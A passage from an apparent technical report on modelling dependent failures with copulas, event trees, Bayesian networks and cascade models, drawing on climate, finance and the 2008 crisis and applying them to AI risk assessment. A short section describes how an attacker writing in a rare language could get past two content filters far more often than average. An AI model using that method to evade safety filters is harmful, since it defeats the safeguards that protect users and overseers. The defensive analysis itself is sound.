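In the example with a tau of 0.5, a Gaussian copula predicts that both scores will exceed their 95th percentiles on 20 of 1,000 days, and a Gumbel copula predicts 30. If the days are independent, these counts will typically vary by about five by chance, so 1,000 days are barely enough to tell the two copulas apart. At the 99th percentile, the predictions are about three and six days, and 1,000 days are not enough. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) observes that finance and insurance rarely have enough data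 to calibrate a copula reliably, and both have much longer records than exist for AI agents. When there is too little data to choose between copula families, the assessor should report results from every family that passes the check.

### "And" and "or" return periods

With one observation a year, the return period is one divided by the yearly probability. For two variables there are two versions:

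T(and) = 1 / (1 − u − v + C(u, v))

T(or) = 1 / (1 − C(u, v))

The first is the average time between years when both exceed their levels, and the second is the average time between years when at least one does. For blocks of another length, both values are multiplied by that length.

In Vienna, both September and October 2023 were exceptionally warm. After removing the warming trend, Laimighofer and Formayer estimated a return period of 53 years for September and 30 years for October. If the two months were independent, the pair would have a return period of 1,590 years. They found a weak link between the months, with a tau of 0.11, and fitted a Gumbel copula, which gave a joint return period of 324 years. The 90% interval runs from 176 to 1,562 years, so its upper end is close to the value under independence.

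They chose the Gumbel because it emphasises the upper tail. That choice matters here even though the dependence is weak. With tau at exactly 0.11, a Gumbel copula gives about 240 years and a Gaussian about 700. (Their 324 years comes from fitting the parameter directly instead of deriving it from tau.)

As with the court filings, dependence matters much less for the "or" return period, which is about 20 years with their copula and 19 if the months are independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes the same contrast in AI agents that work in several steps. Clustered errors make a run more likely to succeed if one wrong step is enough to ruin it, but more likely to fail if two steps act as backups for each other.

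A joint return period also corresponds to many pairs of values, from a huge payment with a fairly long delay to a moderate payment with a very long delay. Albernaz and colleagues calculate the whole curve of such pairs and report one point on it. The pairs on the company's curve would be equally rare but could cost it very different amounts, so it should calculate the loss at several of them.

### Rain and storm surge on Haidian Island

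About four typhoons a year affect Haidian, a low-lying island on the coast of southern China. In July 2014 a typhoon brought the surrounding city 509 mm of rain in a day and a storm surge of 3.83 m. It killed eight people and caused nearly $1.4 billion in losses. *Joint Risk of Rainfall and Storm Surges during Typhoons* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses earlier records to estimate how often such combinations of rain and surge occur.

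The researchers took 128 typhoons that came within 500 km between 1974 and 2012 and combined each one's wind speed, central pressure and distance into a single score. They then fitted marginals to the typhoon score, the daily rain and the daily surge. The dependence was weak, with a tau of 0.25 between typhoon score and rain, 0.14 between rain and surge, and 0.10 between typhoon score and surge. Of the five copula families they compared, the Gumbel had the lowest AIC for every pair. For rain and surge, its AIC was −971, against −837 for the Student t and −570 for the Clayton.

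The table gives the probability that every quantity named in the column exceeds the level in the first column. Xu and colleagues calculated the first three columns of probabilities. The last column is the product of the two marginal probabilities.

| Level | Typhoon, rain and surge | The same, if independent | Rain and surge | The same, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-year | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
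| 10-year | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 20-year | 0.011 | 0.000125 | 0.012 | 0.0025 |
| 50-year | 0.004 | 0.000008 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 100-year | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

At the 100-year level, dependence makes the triple event 2,000 times as likely, shortening its return period from a million years to 500. But this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of dependence, because the typhoon is a shared cause of the rain and the surge rather than a separate hazard. When both are extreme, there is nearly always a strong typhoon. Counting the typhoon separately therefore hardly changes the real probability, but it divides the probability calculated under independence by 100. For rain and surge alone, which are what flood the island, dependence makes the joint event 20 times as likely.

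*Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* defines the likelihood multiplication factor as the joint probability of two extremes divided by the product of their marginal probabilities. On Haidian Island, it rises from 1.7 at the 5-year level to 20 at the 100-year level because of tail dependence. As the extremes get rarer, the product shrinks with the square of the marginal probability, while the joint probability shrinks only in proportion to it. So an AI developer couldn't apply a factor measured on moderately bad days to catastrophic ones.

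Even the Gumbel copula may understate the risk of extreme rain and surge occurring together. Xu and colleagues also estimated upper tail dependence from the data, and got 0.30 for rain and surge. Their fitted copula implies only about 0.2, since it gives a 0.002 probability that both exceed levels that each has a 0.01 probability of exceeding. Estimates of tail dependence rest on few storms, so the gap could be noise, but a tail check should reveal this sort of discrepancy.

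The return periods look doubtful. The "five-year" rainfall is 46 mm in a day, which seems far too little for an island with this many typhoons. The study may have treated the wettest fifth of its typhoon days as five-year events, which would explain the low figure. If so, all the return periods are too long, but the comparison with independence still holds because it depends only on percentiles.

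The risk is much higher when the shared cause is present. The chance that rain and surge both pass their 50-year levels is 22.5% given a typhoon of at least 50-year strength, compared with 0.4% overall. A company could similarly calculate its agent's risk given an outage at the cloud provider, and use the result to decide when to stop payments.

### Perrier's logistics simulation

Perrier appears to have made the closest published attempt to use copulas for AI risk. The example is a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. Perrier compares the business with no AI, with AI for picking only, and with AI at every stage. Perrier invented all the numbers to illustrate the method and calls the results hypothetical.

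Without AI, the forecasting error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Picking takes 10 units of time on average and delivery about 3. AI reduces the standard deviation of the forecasting error to 10, the usual picking time to 8 and the usual delivery time to about 2.4. But each AI stage also has a small chance, about 2% for forecasting and picking, of drawing its value from a separate distribution that represents extreme failures. A Gaussian copula links the stages, and Perrier adds the three values to get a total for each run.

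Perrier builds a separate version with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The states are normal operation, minor failure and major failure, each with its own range of costs. In this model, AI makes minor failures less likely but adds a small chance of going straight to a major one.

The results use two common measures from finance. The 95% value at risk is the total that 95% of runs do not exceed. The expected shortfall is the average total in the worst 5% of runs.

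| Model | AI use | Mean | Chance of a high total | 95% value at risk | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 0.17 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.86 | 0.11 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.83 | 0.05 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 0.04 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.36 | 0.06 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
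| Markov chain | All stages | 43.94 | 0.11 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

A high total means more than 30 in the copula model and more than 100 in the Markov chain.

Using AI at every stage cuts the value at risk by 29% in the copula model and raises it by 82% in the Markov chain. The two versions also measure cost differently, so this doesn't show that one way of modelling dependence is safer than the other. Even without AI, the average total is three times as high in the Markov chain. The models agree that full AI use raises expected shortfall, by 25% in the copula model and 62% in the Markov chain. Value at risk can miss this increase because a failure that occurs in 2% of runs may lie entirely beyond the 95% threshold. When only picking uses AI, the models disagree on both measures.

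The copula has little effect on these results. Perrier doesn't report a run with independent stages, but we can estimate the result for the case without AI. The variances of the three stages are 225, 20 and about 3, so the total has a standard deviation of about 15.7 and a 95% value at risk of about 39. The copula raises the value at risk by about a tenth, to 42.84. Forecasting error accounts for 91% of the variance when the stages are independent, so most of the fall in value at risk with full AI comes from the assumption that AI forecasts are a third less variable.

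Several details of the model would need to change before anyone used it with real data. The "extreme" forecasting errors have a mean of only about 3.7, while the ordinary AI error has a standard deviation of 10. About a third of ordinary errors exceed 10 in either direction, compared with one in twenty of the "extreme" ones. The extreme picking failures also have almost no effect. When only picking uses AI, ordinary picking and delivery times alone would produce a mean of about 10.9, which accounts for essentially all of the reported 10.86.

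The forecasting error can also be positive or negative. The published mean matches a plain sum of the error and the two times, which implies that underestimating demand by 30% takes 30 off the total, so a bad forecast could offset a slow delivery. Perrier links forecasting to picking because too much or too little stock slows the pickers down. A Gaussian copula can't represent that, because it makes picking times rise steadily with the error, so large errors in one direction go with fast picking. Using the absolute size of the error would fix both problems.

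Perrier suggests starting with distributions from similar systems without AI, such as older warehouse robots, and explains how to update them as data on the AI system come in. This is a sensible way to get marginals, but the dependence between stages also needs data, and the simulation sets that dependence by judgement. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) similarly assumes the parameters of the three copula families it uses to link cyberattacks and faults in automated vehicles. Such studies can show how sensitive a result is to dependence, but they aren't evidence of how strong the dependence is in real AI systems.

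### AI quantities that suit the method

Copulas work best with quantities that can take many values and rarely tie. For AI systems, these include the length of an outage, the time staff take to notice or repair a fault, and the financial cost of an incident. The number of people affected also works if it is usually large, because it is then close to continuous. Severity grades from 1 to 5 work poorly because so many incidents share a grade that ranking them produces mostly ties.

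The amount of computation that customers use is another candidate. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, models the cost of AI subscriptions from the number of requests and the tokens, or pieces of text, that each one uses. Both are continuous for practical purposes, and providers log them automatically. But many subscriptions cap usage, and everyone who reaches the cap has the same recorded value. This hides differences among the heaviest users, whose data an analyst needs to estimate tail dependence. Gomes recommends statistical methods that treat capped values as minimums. These methods help with the marginals, but a copula fitted to the capped data would still need a similar correction.

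AI lacks a common measure of intensity. Insurers can relate the damage from a storm to its wind speed, and everyone in its path experiences the same storm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that the failure of a widely used AI model would spread losses through a different mechanism than a storm does. Assessors can measure how long an outage lasts, but there is no obvious unit for how badly a model has gone wrong, so they will mostly have to measure the consequences.

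Safeguards may offer the best opportunity to fit a copula. Many filters give each request a suspicion score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Developers tend to record only whether the filter blocked the request, which discards most of the information. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and a developer tests both on 2,000 of them. If the filters are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 0.2, so the count will probably be zero and give little information about dependence. The scores provide 2,000 pairs of continuous values, enough to estimate tau well and to check whether the filters' lowest 5% or 10% of scores tend to fall on the same requests. A miss is a harmful request with a low score, so the lower tail is the dangerous one, and the developer should include the Clayton copula among the candidates. The estimate for the lowest 1% would still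 depend on the choice of copula family.

Most data on AI failures record only whether an answer was right or wrong. Chen and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) apply copulas to such data by assuming that each yes-or-no result comes from a hidden continuous score.

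## How dependence models go wrong

Assuming a hidden score makes it possible to fit a copula to right-or-wrong answers, but such answers contain very little information about which copula is correct.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests in a test, and 3% get past both. These results determine the copula at only one point, where both filters' scores are in their lowest 10%. A Gaussian copula and a Clayton copula can both reproduce the 3% exactly. The developer then tightens both filters until each misses only 1%. The Gaussian copula predicts that 0.11% of harmful requests will get past both filters and the Clayton copula predicts 0.21%, but the test results give no reason to prefer either figure.

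Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, work out how much freedom yes-or-no data leave. Kendall's tau for the hidden scores can be anything from

4 × P(both work) × P(both fail) − 1

up to

1 − 4 × P(only the first fails) × P(only the second fails)

For the two filters, the range is −0.90 to 0.98. The gap between the limits is never less than 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores can be dependent even when results are independent. Suppose two hidden scores are identical half the time and exact opposites the other half, and each system fails when its score is below the median. The systems then fail together on a quarter of tasks, as they would if they were unrelated.

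Calculating tau from the yes-or-no results is worse, because nearly every pair of observations is tied. Two filters that miss the same 1% of requests have a tau of only about 0.02. An analyst who put that value into the usual formula for the Clayton copula would predict that 0.02% of requests get past both filters, about a fiftieth of the true rate.

The problem is easy to notice because every one-parameter copula family that can match the joint rate fits equally well, so the AIC can't separate them. The best remedy is to record the scores. If the developer only needs the joint failure rate at the threshold it tested, it can count joint failures and doesn't need a copula. *A Note on Identification of Bivariate Copulas for Discrete Count Data* (Trivedi and Zimmer, 2017) finds that the problem shrinks when the model includes explanatory variables that make the outcomes vary more. For a filter,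 these might be the length or language of the request. Genest and Neslehova still consider copulas legitimate for discrete data, particularly in simulations that test how sensitive a conclusion is to dependence.

### Correlation mistaken for dependence

An assessor who reports only a correlation can miss dependence altogether. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace the common mistakes to the assumption that linear correlation, a natural measure of dependence for normal and closely related distributions, works equally well for others.

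Suppose an AI system forecasts demand for a warehouse like Perrier's, where errors in either direction slow the pickers. Its errors are −20%, −10%, 0, 10% and 20%, equally often, and the warehouse then runs 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 hours late. The forecasting error completely determines the delay, yet their correlation is zero. Tau is also zero, so switching to ranks doesn't help. A 20% overestimate and a four-hour delay coincide on 20% of days, but would coincide on only 8% if error and delay were independent. A plot of the data would show the U-shape, and using the size of the error without its sign would again fix the problem.

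Yes-or-no failures can also be strongly linked even when their correlation is low. If one filter misses 1% of harmful requests and another misses 10%, the correlation between their misses can't be higher than 0.30. At that value, every request that gets past the better filter also gets past the worse one. A reader who saw only "0.30" would probably think the filters were nearly independent. Reporting the probability that the worse filter misses a request when the better one does, which here is 100%, avoids the misunderstanding.

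### Extrapolation and the argument over return periods

A copula gives a probability for any level of severity, even far beyond the data. The company in the previous section might have 1,000 days of records and want to know which combinations of payment and delay have a joint return period of 20 years. Its records would contain 0.14 such days on average, so the answer would depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

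In *An uncertain journey around the tails of multivariate hydrological distributions*, Serinaldi criticises the widespread belief that more refined formulas make extrapolated tails more accurate; adding parameters does not increase the number of extreme days in the record.

Serinaldi also criticises how hydrologists choose which of the combinations with the same joint probability an engineer should plan for. Analysts often overlook both this choice and the uncertainty around it. Two engineers could use the same data to build flood walls of different heights, and both could correctly describe their walls as 20-year walls.

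*One hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) defends the return period as easy to use and understand, provided that its assumptions hold. Researchers can partly resolve the ambiguity in its definition by choosing one that suits their problem. Michailidi, Balistrocchi and Bacchi (2016), in *It's T time*, tie the return period to failures of the structure being designed. This removes much of the ambiguity, because an embankment either holds or doesn't, and the hydrologist can count every combination of conditions that would breach it. Albernaz and colleagues choose a definition to suit the combination of heat and dry air. But their rule for picking one point on the curve favours the highest temperatures, and someone who cared more about humidity would pick a different point.

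Defining the event by its consequences works for AI too. "A loss larger than our cash reserve" is one event with one probability, whichever mix of payment and delay causes it. The objection about extrapolation still applies, though. A 20-year return period also assumes that conditions stay the same on average, and no company will run the same AI agent for 20 years. The probability of such a loss in the next three months would be easier to defend.

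To check whether the data support a predicted joint probability, an assessor can multiply it by the number of observations. If the result is below about five, the estimate depends mostly on the copula formula rather than on the data. The assessor can still give an upper limit without a copula, because the joint probability can't exceed the smaller of the two marginal probabilities.

### Too many pairs

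With n failure modes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 failure modes and 1,225 for 50. Each pair needs its own evidence. Suppose a developer tests 50 failure modes on 10,000 tasks, and each occurs on 1% of them independently. Each pair would have one joint failure on average, but by chance four or five of the 1,225 pairs would have at least five. A report of the "strongest links" would list exactly those pairs. Repeating the count on new tasks would show that the links were due to chance.

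When people estimate the correlation for each pair separately, their estimates may also contradict each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, so an expert's estimate of 0.5 would be inconsistent with the other two.

Vine copulas solve this second problem by building a joint distribution out of two-variable copulas. For three failure modes A, B and C, a vine might use one copula for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for A and C once B is known. Any set of such copulas gives a valid joint distribution, and each can come from a different family, so one pair can have strong tail dependence while another has none.

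A vine doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. A full vine for 50 failure modes contains 1,225 copulas, and most of them describe the dependence between two failures given several others, which is harder to estimate than the dependence between two failures alone. Analysts usually assume that each of these copulas keeps the same shape whatever the values of the other variables. They also have to choose how to arrange the pairs, and for 10 variables there are about 490 trillion arrangements. A common shortcut is to keep only the first layer, which leaves 49 copulas. This assumes conditional independence in all the other layers, so it can miss a cause that makes many safeguards fail at once.

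If the assessor can name the shared causes, it is usually better to model them directly. With a single shared cause and 50 failure modes, the assessor needs 50 estimates of how strongly each mode responds to the cause, and the failures are independent for any given value of the cause. Banks used this simplification for loans, with the state of the economy as the shared cause.

### The Gaussian copula and the 2008 crisis

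MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the method back to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who modelled pools of company loans between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek assumed that the values of the companies' assets follow a joint normal distribution. For a large pool in which every loan has the same probability of default p and every pair of companies has the same correlation ρ, the probability that at most a share x of the loans default is

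P(L ≤ x) = N([√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)] / √ρ)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. The average share of defaults is p whatever the correlation, but the chance of a disaster is not. The table applies the formula to loans that each have a 2% chance of default, a typical five-year figure for companies near the bottom of the "investment grade" range.

| Correlation | Chance that more than 10% default | Chance that more than half default |
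| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1 in 540 |
| 0.8 | 4.9% | 1 in 92 |

Moderate losses are about equally likely in all three rows, so a record of moderate losses would hardly help anyone tell the correlations apart.

David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, introduced copulas by name to the modelling of company defaults around 1999. Actuaries had used them for couples' annuities, because the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying. Li replaced deaths with defaults, which made it possible to model when companies default as well as whether they do.

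The main use was to value collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank puts loans or bonds into a pool and sells claims on the income in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Its rating therefore depends heavily on the correlation between defaults.

The CDOs that did the most damage in 2008 were made from tranches of other mortgage securities. Banks bundled mortgages into securities, then bundled the riskier tranches of those securities, often rated BBB, into new CDOs, most of which the rating agencies rated AAA. MacKenzie (2011) reports in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* that the two largest agencies assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of mortgage. An interviewee told MacKenzie that the business would not have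 been viable at 0.5.

Mortgage securities had rarely defaulted, so there was little data, and Standard & Poor's seems to have carried the figure of 0.3 over from companies in the same industry. It did not look reckless, since one estimate from losses between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06, but house prices rose almost continuously in those years. The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. One group gave the mortgage securities credit for containing loans from many regions, and another gave the CDO credit for containing many securities, although all the securities were exposed to the same national fall in house prices.

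In about 2006, some specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the securities. These CDOs were not their responsibility and the method was crude, so they never wrote up the result.

When house prices fell, the securities failed together. MacKenzie tracks "events of default", which typically mean that a pool has become worth less than the face value of its top tranches. These events occurred in about 30% of the mortgage-based CDOs issued in 2005, over 40% of those from the first half of 2006, and over 70% of those from the second half. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put the losses on such CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion estimate for the whole crisis.

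In the widely read magazine article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's Gaussian copula formula for the financial crisis and wrote that people making money from it had ignored warnings. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) reject this account in *A device for being able to book P&L*. They point out that the rating agencies mostly used simpler models than Li's, and that the specialists in banks' derivatives departments who used the sophisticated versions made large but not fatal losses. Most modellers who gave an opinion before the crisis criticised the Gaussian copula. They kept using it partly because accountants and risk controllers accepted it, which let traders count a ten-year deal's expected profit towards the current year's bonus.

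MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on how banks exploited the ratings. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce enough AAA tranches. High yields usually mean high risk, so these programs in effect searched for risks that the agencies' models underestimated. Demand for BBB tranches also displaced traditional buyers, who had examined the mortgages carefully. Using the model thus made the mortgages worse and the defaults more correlated.

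The evidence favours MacKenzie and Spears on Li's role, but it doesn't show that the models were sound. The trade depended on a correlation estimate that was much too low, and incentives help explain why so few people looked for a better one. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the worst outcome about 120 times as likely without changing the copula family. Critics often single out the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, but an agency that switched to a t copula and kept the correlation at 0.3 could still have been badly wrong.

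The related market for CDOs of company debt showed a visible warning sign. The model allowed only one correlation per pool, but traders always needed a higher correlation to match the price of the safest tranche than to match the prices of the middle ones. On some days in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford, no correlation could reproduce the prices. An AI assessor should be similarly suspicious of a dependence model if mild failures imply one parameter value and severe failures another.

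The remedy that the specialists tried in 2006 applies directly to AI. Suppose a hospital buys a scan reader, a triage tool and a record checker from three companies, each with a good safety report. If all three products run on the same underlying model, the separate reports can't show how often the products fail together. The hospital has to examine the components they share.

### Dependence that changes

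Even a correct estimate goes out of date as the climate warms. Higher temperatures make hot, dry summers more common, and warming may also change how closely heat and drought go together. Climate researchers can remove the temperature trend before fitting a copula, as Laimighofer and Formayer did in Vienna, or let the copula's parameters change over time. A change in the dependence itself is harder to detect because estimates from a few decades of weather vary a lot by chance.

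AI assessors have months of data instead of the decades available to climate researchers. A decent estimate of a 1 in 10,000 joint failure rate requires 250,000 tasks, which a company running 1,000 tasks a day needs 250 days to collect. If it replaces its model every four months, it will never have enough from one version.

Pooling the versions creates a different error by making independent failures look linked. Suppose the old model and its filter each failed on 10% of tasks, the new model and filter each fail on 1%, and the failures are independent in both periods. With equal numbers of tasks from each period, both fail on about 0.5% of the pooled tasks, but multiplying their pooled failure rates of 5.5% gives only about 0.3%. The update accounts for the whole difference. If dependence disappears when the analyst separates the versions, pooling was the likely cause.

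Attackers deliberately change the dependence between failures. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of ordinary requests and on half of the requests in one rare language, with independent failures within each group. If that language makes up one request in 1,000, both safeguards fail on about 0.035% of all traffic. An attacker who writes only in that language gets past both 25% of the time, about 700 times as often. A copula fitted to all the traffic would hide this weakness by averaging over it, much as the ratings did with the riskiest mortgage securities that the banks' programs picked out.

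The assessor should weight each condition by how often it occurs when assessing accidents, but for attacks, the worst condition an attacker could plausibly find matters more than the average. Attackers may also find conditions that nobody has tested, so the developer should pay people to look for them and treat the worst result so far as a minimum estimate of the worst case. A sudden rise in requests from a normally rare category is a sign that someone outside the developer has found such a condition.

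### Tests for a fitted model

An assessor should first test the model on joint failures that were not used to fit it. The most recent period is a better test than a random sample, because a random sample comes from the same conditions as the rest of the data. If the model predicts 10 joint failures and 20 occur, chance is a poor explanation, because a count that high would occur less than once in 200 tests if the model were correct. Like the trial of court filings, this test works only for failures that are fairly common.

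Passing a test on data from a quiet period isn't enough to validate a dependence model. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would have looked cautious against mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002. The test data should therefore include some stress, such as an outage, a simulated attack or a batch of unusually hard tasks.

The assessor should also fit other copula families to the data, including one with tail dependence where the variables reach harmful extremes together, and vary the strength of dependence within each family. If a plausible change to the family or the strength would reverse the decision to deploy a system, the data don't yet support that decision.

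Finally, the developer should refit after every change to the model, its filter or its instructions. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose joint failures rise from 25 to 40 in 25,000 tasks. If the two versions ran on separate samples, the increase is about 1.9 standard errors, which could be chance. If they ran on the same tasks and 20 of the joint failures are common to both, the comparison is between 5 failures that disappeared and 20 that are new. That difference is 3 standard errors, which is good reason to stop using the old estimate.

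## Modelling failures that cause other failures

A copula can pass all of these tests and still be useless for predicting the effect of a change. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to order a drug each day. The hospital records how far each order falls short of what the wards need and how many treatments doctors postpone. Doctors tend to postpone many treatments on days with large shortfalls, and a copula can describe this pattern accurately.

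Two causes could produce the pattern, and the same copula fits both because it has no causal direction. The shortfalls might cause the postponements, because wards run out of the drug. Or flu outbreaks might cause both, because they raise demand above the model's forecast and keep staff at home. If the hospital buys a better model, postponements will fall in the first case and barely change in the second.

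Replacing one marginal distribution and keeping everything else fixed also gives wrong results in a cascade, because when one failure causes another, changing the distribution of the first changes the distribution of the second. An analyst who substituted the new, smaller shortfalls this way would predict exactly as many postponements as before, however good the new model was.

### One chain in four kinds of model

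Suppose the AI model orders too little and the pharmacist who approves orders misses the mistake, so the ward runs out and doctors postpone treatments.

An event tree starts from one failure and branches wherever something could stop it. Here the model orders too little on 2% of days, and the pharmacist misses 25% of those mistakes. After a missed mistake, the ward runs out 40% of the time, and in half of those cases it can't borrow from another hospital.

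| Outcome | Calculation | Share of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order is large enough | | 98% |
| The pharmacist catches the mistake | 2% × 75% | 1.5% |
| The pharmacist misses it, but stocks last | 2% × 25% × 60% | 0.3% |
| The ward runs out and borrows the drug | 2% × 25% × 40% × 50% | 0.1% |
| The ward runs out and doctors postpone treatments | 2% × 25% × 40% × 50% | 0.1% |

Doctors postpone treatments about once every 1,000 days. The tree represents the chain rule of probability, so each probability has to be conditional on the whole path before it. Halving any one of the four probabilities would halve the harm, so the hospital can start with whichever is cheapest to improve. Trees get large quickly, though, and ten points with two branches each can lead to 1,024 outcomes.

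A Bayesian network makes it easier to include causes outside the chain. It is a diagram with arrows between events, and a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of the events with arrows leading into it. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the joint probability is

P(all events) = product over events of P(this event, given its direct causes)

Suppose flu outbreaks occur on 10% of days. The model orders too little on 11% of flu days and 1% of other days. The pharmacist, who is busier during an outbreak, would miss 70% of mistakes on flu days and 20% on other days. The averages across all days are still 2% and 25%, but the share of days on which a mistake gets past the pharmacist is

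10% × 11% × 70% + 90% × 1% × 20% = 0.95%

An event tree that used the two averages would give 0.5%, so it would understate the harm by almost half.

To predict the effect of a change, the analyst removes the arrows into the variable the hospital is changing and sets that variable to its new value. Suppose an automatic check replaces the pharmacist and misses 25% of mistakes whether or not there is flu. Its average miss rate is no lower than the pharmacist's, yet the share of days on which a mistake gets through falls from 0.95% to 0.5%. This prediction depends on the arrows being right. Several arrangements of arrows often fit the data equally well, so the analyst also needs experiments or knowledge of how the hospital works.

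Murray and colleagues used Bayesian networks for their cyberattack scenarios. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes using them for teams of AI agents, giving each agent's failure probability as a range instead of a single figure. This produces a range for the whole team, and an analyst can trace how much of its width comes from limited evidence about the agents, from uncertainty about how people will use them, or from the rule for combining the estimates.

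A Markov chain also models time, which makes it useful when the harm depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. The hospital is in one state, such as normal operation, an unnoticed shortage or a ward without the drug, and each day it has a fixed probability of moving to another. Suppose that on each day of an unnoticed shortage, staff have a 30% chance of fixing it and the ward has a 20% chance of running out. The ward eventually runs out in 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, of shortages, as in the event tree. If staff had a 60% chance of fixing the shortage each day, the figure would fall to 25%.

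The model's predictions depend only on the current state, so it gives a shortage on its fourth day the same chance of emptying the shelves as a new one. That is wrong for a drug that the ward uses daily. The analyst can fix this by making each day of the shortage a separate state. Perrier's Markov chain would need a similar change if long failures are harder to end than short ones.

Network models are for failures that spread among many similar units. In the event tree, borrowing the drug prevents harm, but it may leave the lender short. A network model has a node for each hospital and a link wherever one borrows from another. If each borrower gives a lender a probability p of running out, then k borrowers give it a probability of

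1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 10%, the probability with two borrowers is 1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 19%. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a formula of this type for AI agents that hear the same error from several others. The formula assumes that each exposure acts independently, which may be wrong for agents. A claim from two sources could be much more persuasive than a claim from one, or no more persuasive if the agent recognises that both sources got it from the same place.

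### How large a cascade gets

The simplest network model ignores who is linked to whom and uses only R, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. If every hospital that runs out borrows from five others, and each lender has a 10% chance of running out as a result, R is 0.5. The first failure triggers R more on average, those trigger R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total is

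1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total | If R is really 0.04 higher | If a check stops a fifth of onward failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100 | 4.2 |

A small error in R, the average number of further failures each failure triggers, hardly changes the expected total when R is 0.5, but the same error multiplies the total by five when R is 0.95. Measuring R precisely enough is difficult. Suppose an assessor traces 100 failures and finds that they triggered 90 more. If the number each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% range for R is about 0.71 to 1.09. The expected total could then be as low as 3.5, or have no limit.

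Most cascades would look harmless even when R is high. With R at 0.9 and the same distribution, 41% of initial failures trigger nothing, and more than half of cascades end after one or two failures. A few very large cascades raise the average to 10 failures. Even with R at 1.2, about 69% of cascades die out by themselves, so five small incidents in a row would be weak evidence that R is below 1.

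Real cascades are finite because they eventually run out of things that can fail. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated an error spreading among 32 agents. The error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64, and in 19.6% when R was 1.20. In a group of this size, raising R above 1 makes a large cascade more likely but far from certain.

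R can also vary with conditions. Suppose it is 0.5 on most days and 0.95 on the 10% of days with flu. With the average R of 0.545, the formula gives an expected total of 2.2. Averaging the totals for the two kinds of day gives 3.8, which is correct if a cascade starts and ends under the same conditions. A shared cause can therefore make cascades worse, so an assessor should estimate R separately for the conditions that raise it.

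A human check lowers R by the share of onward failures it stops. The last column of the table shows that even a mediocre check is valuable when R is near 1. But as a cascade grows, hospital staff have more to check and may catch fewer mistakes, which would raise R.

A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts a system after a set amount of failure, doesn't have this problem because it cuts R to zero as soon as it acts. If it stops a cascade after two rounds of onward failures, the expected total is 1 + R + R², which is 2.9 when R is 0.95 and only 3.6 when R is 1.2. Speed matters more than accuracy here. However, a breaker that halts drug orders could itself cause a shortage.

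### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and the computers crashed. This was an ordinary software failure, not an AI one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had crashed, so R between computers in the branching model was zero. An analyst who assumed that the failures had spread from a single machine, and estimated R from the total number of crashes, would have put it at 0.9999999.

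A cascade of other failures followed the shutdown. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which cost it $380 million in revenue and $170 million in expenses. Its chief executive said that a crew-tracking tool could not process the huge number of changes after the shutdown. Cancelled flights leave crews in the wrong cities, which makes later flights harder to staff. In England, the NHS said that problems with a system for appointments and patient records had disrupted most GP practices. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and visits for the day.

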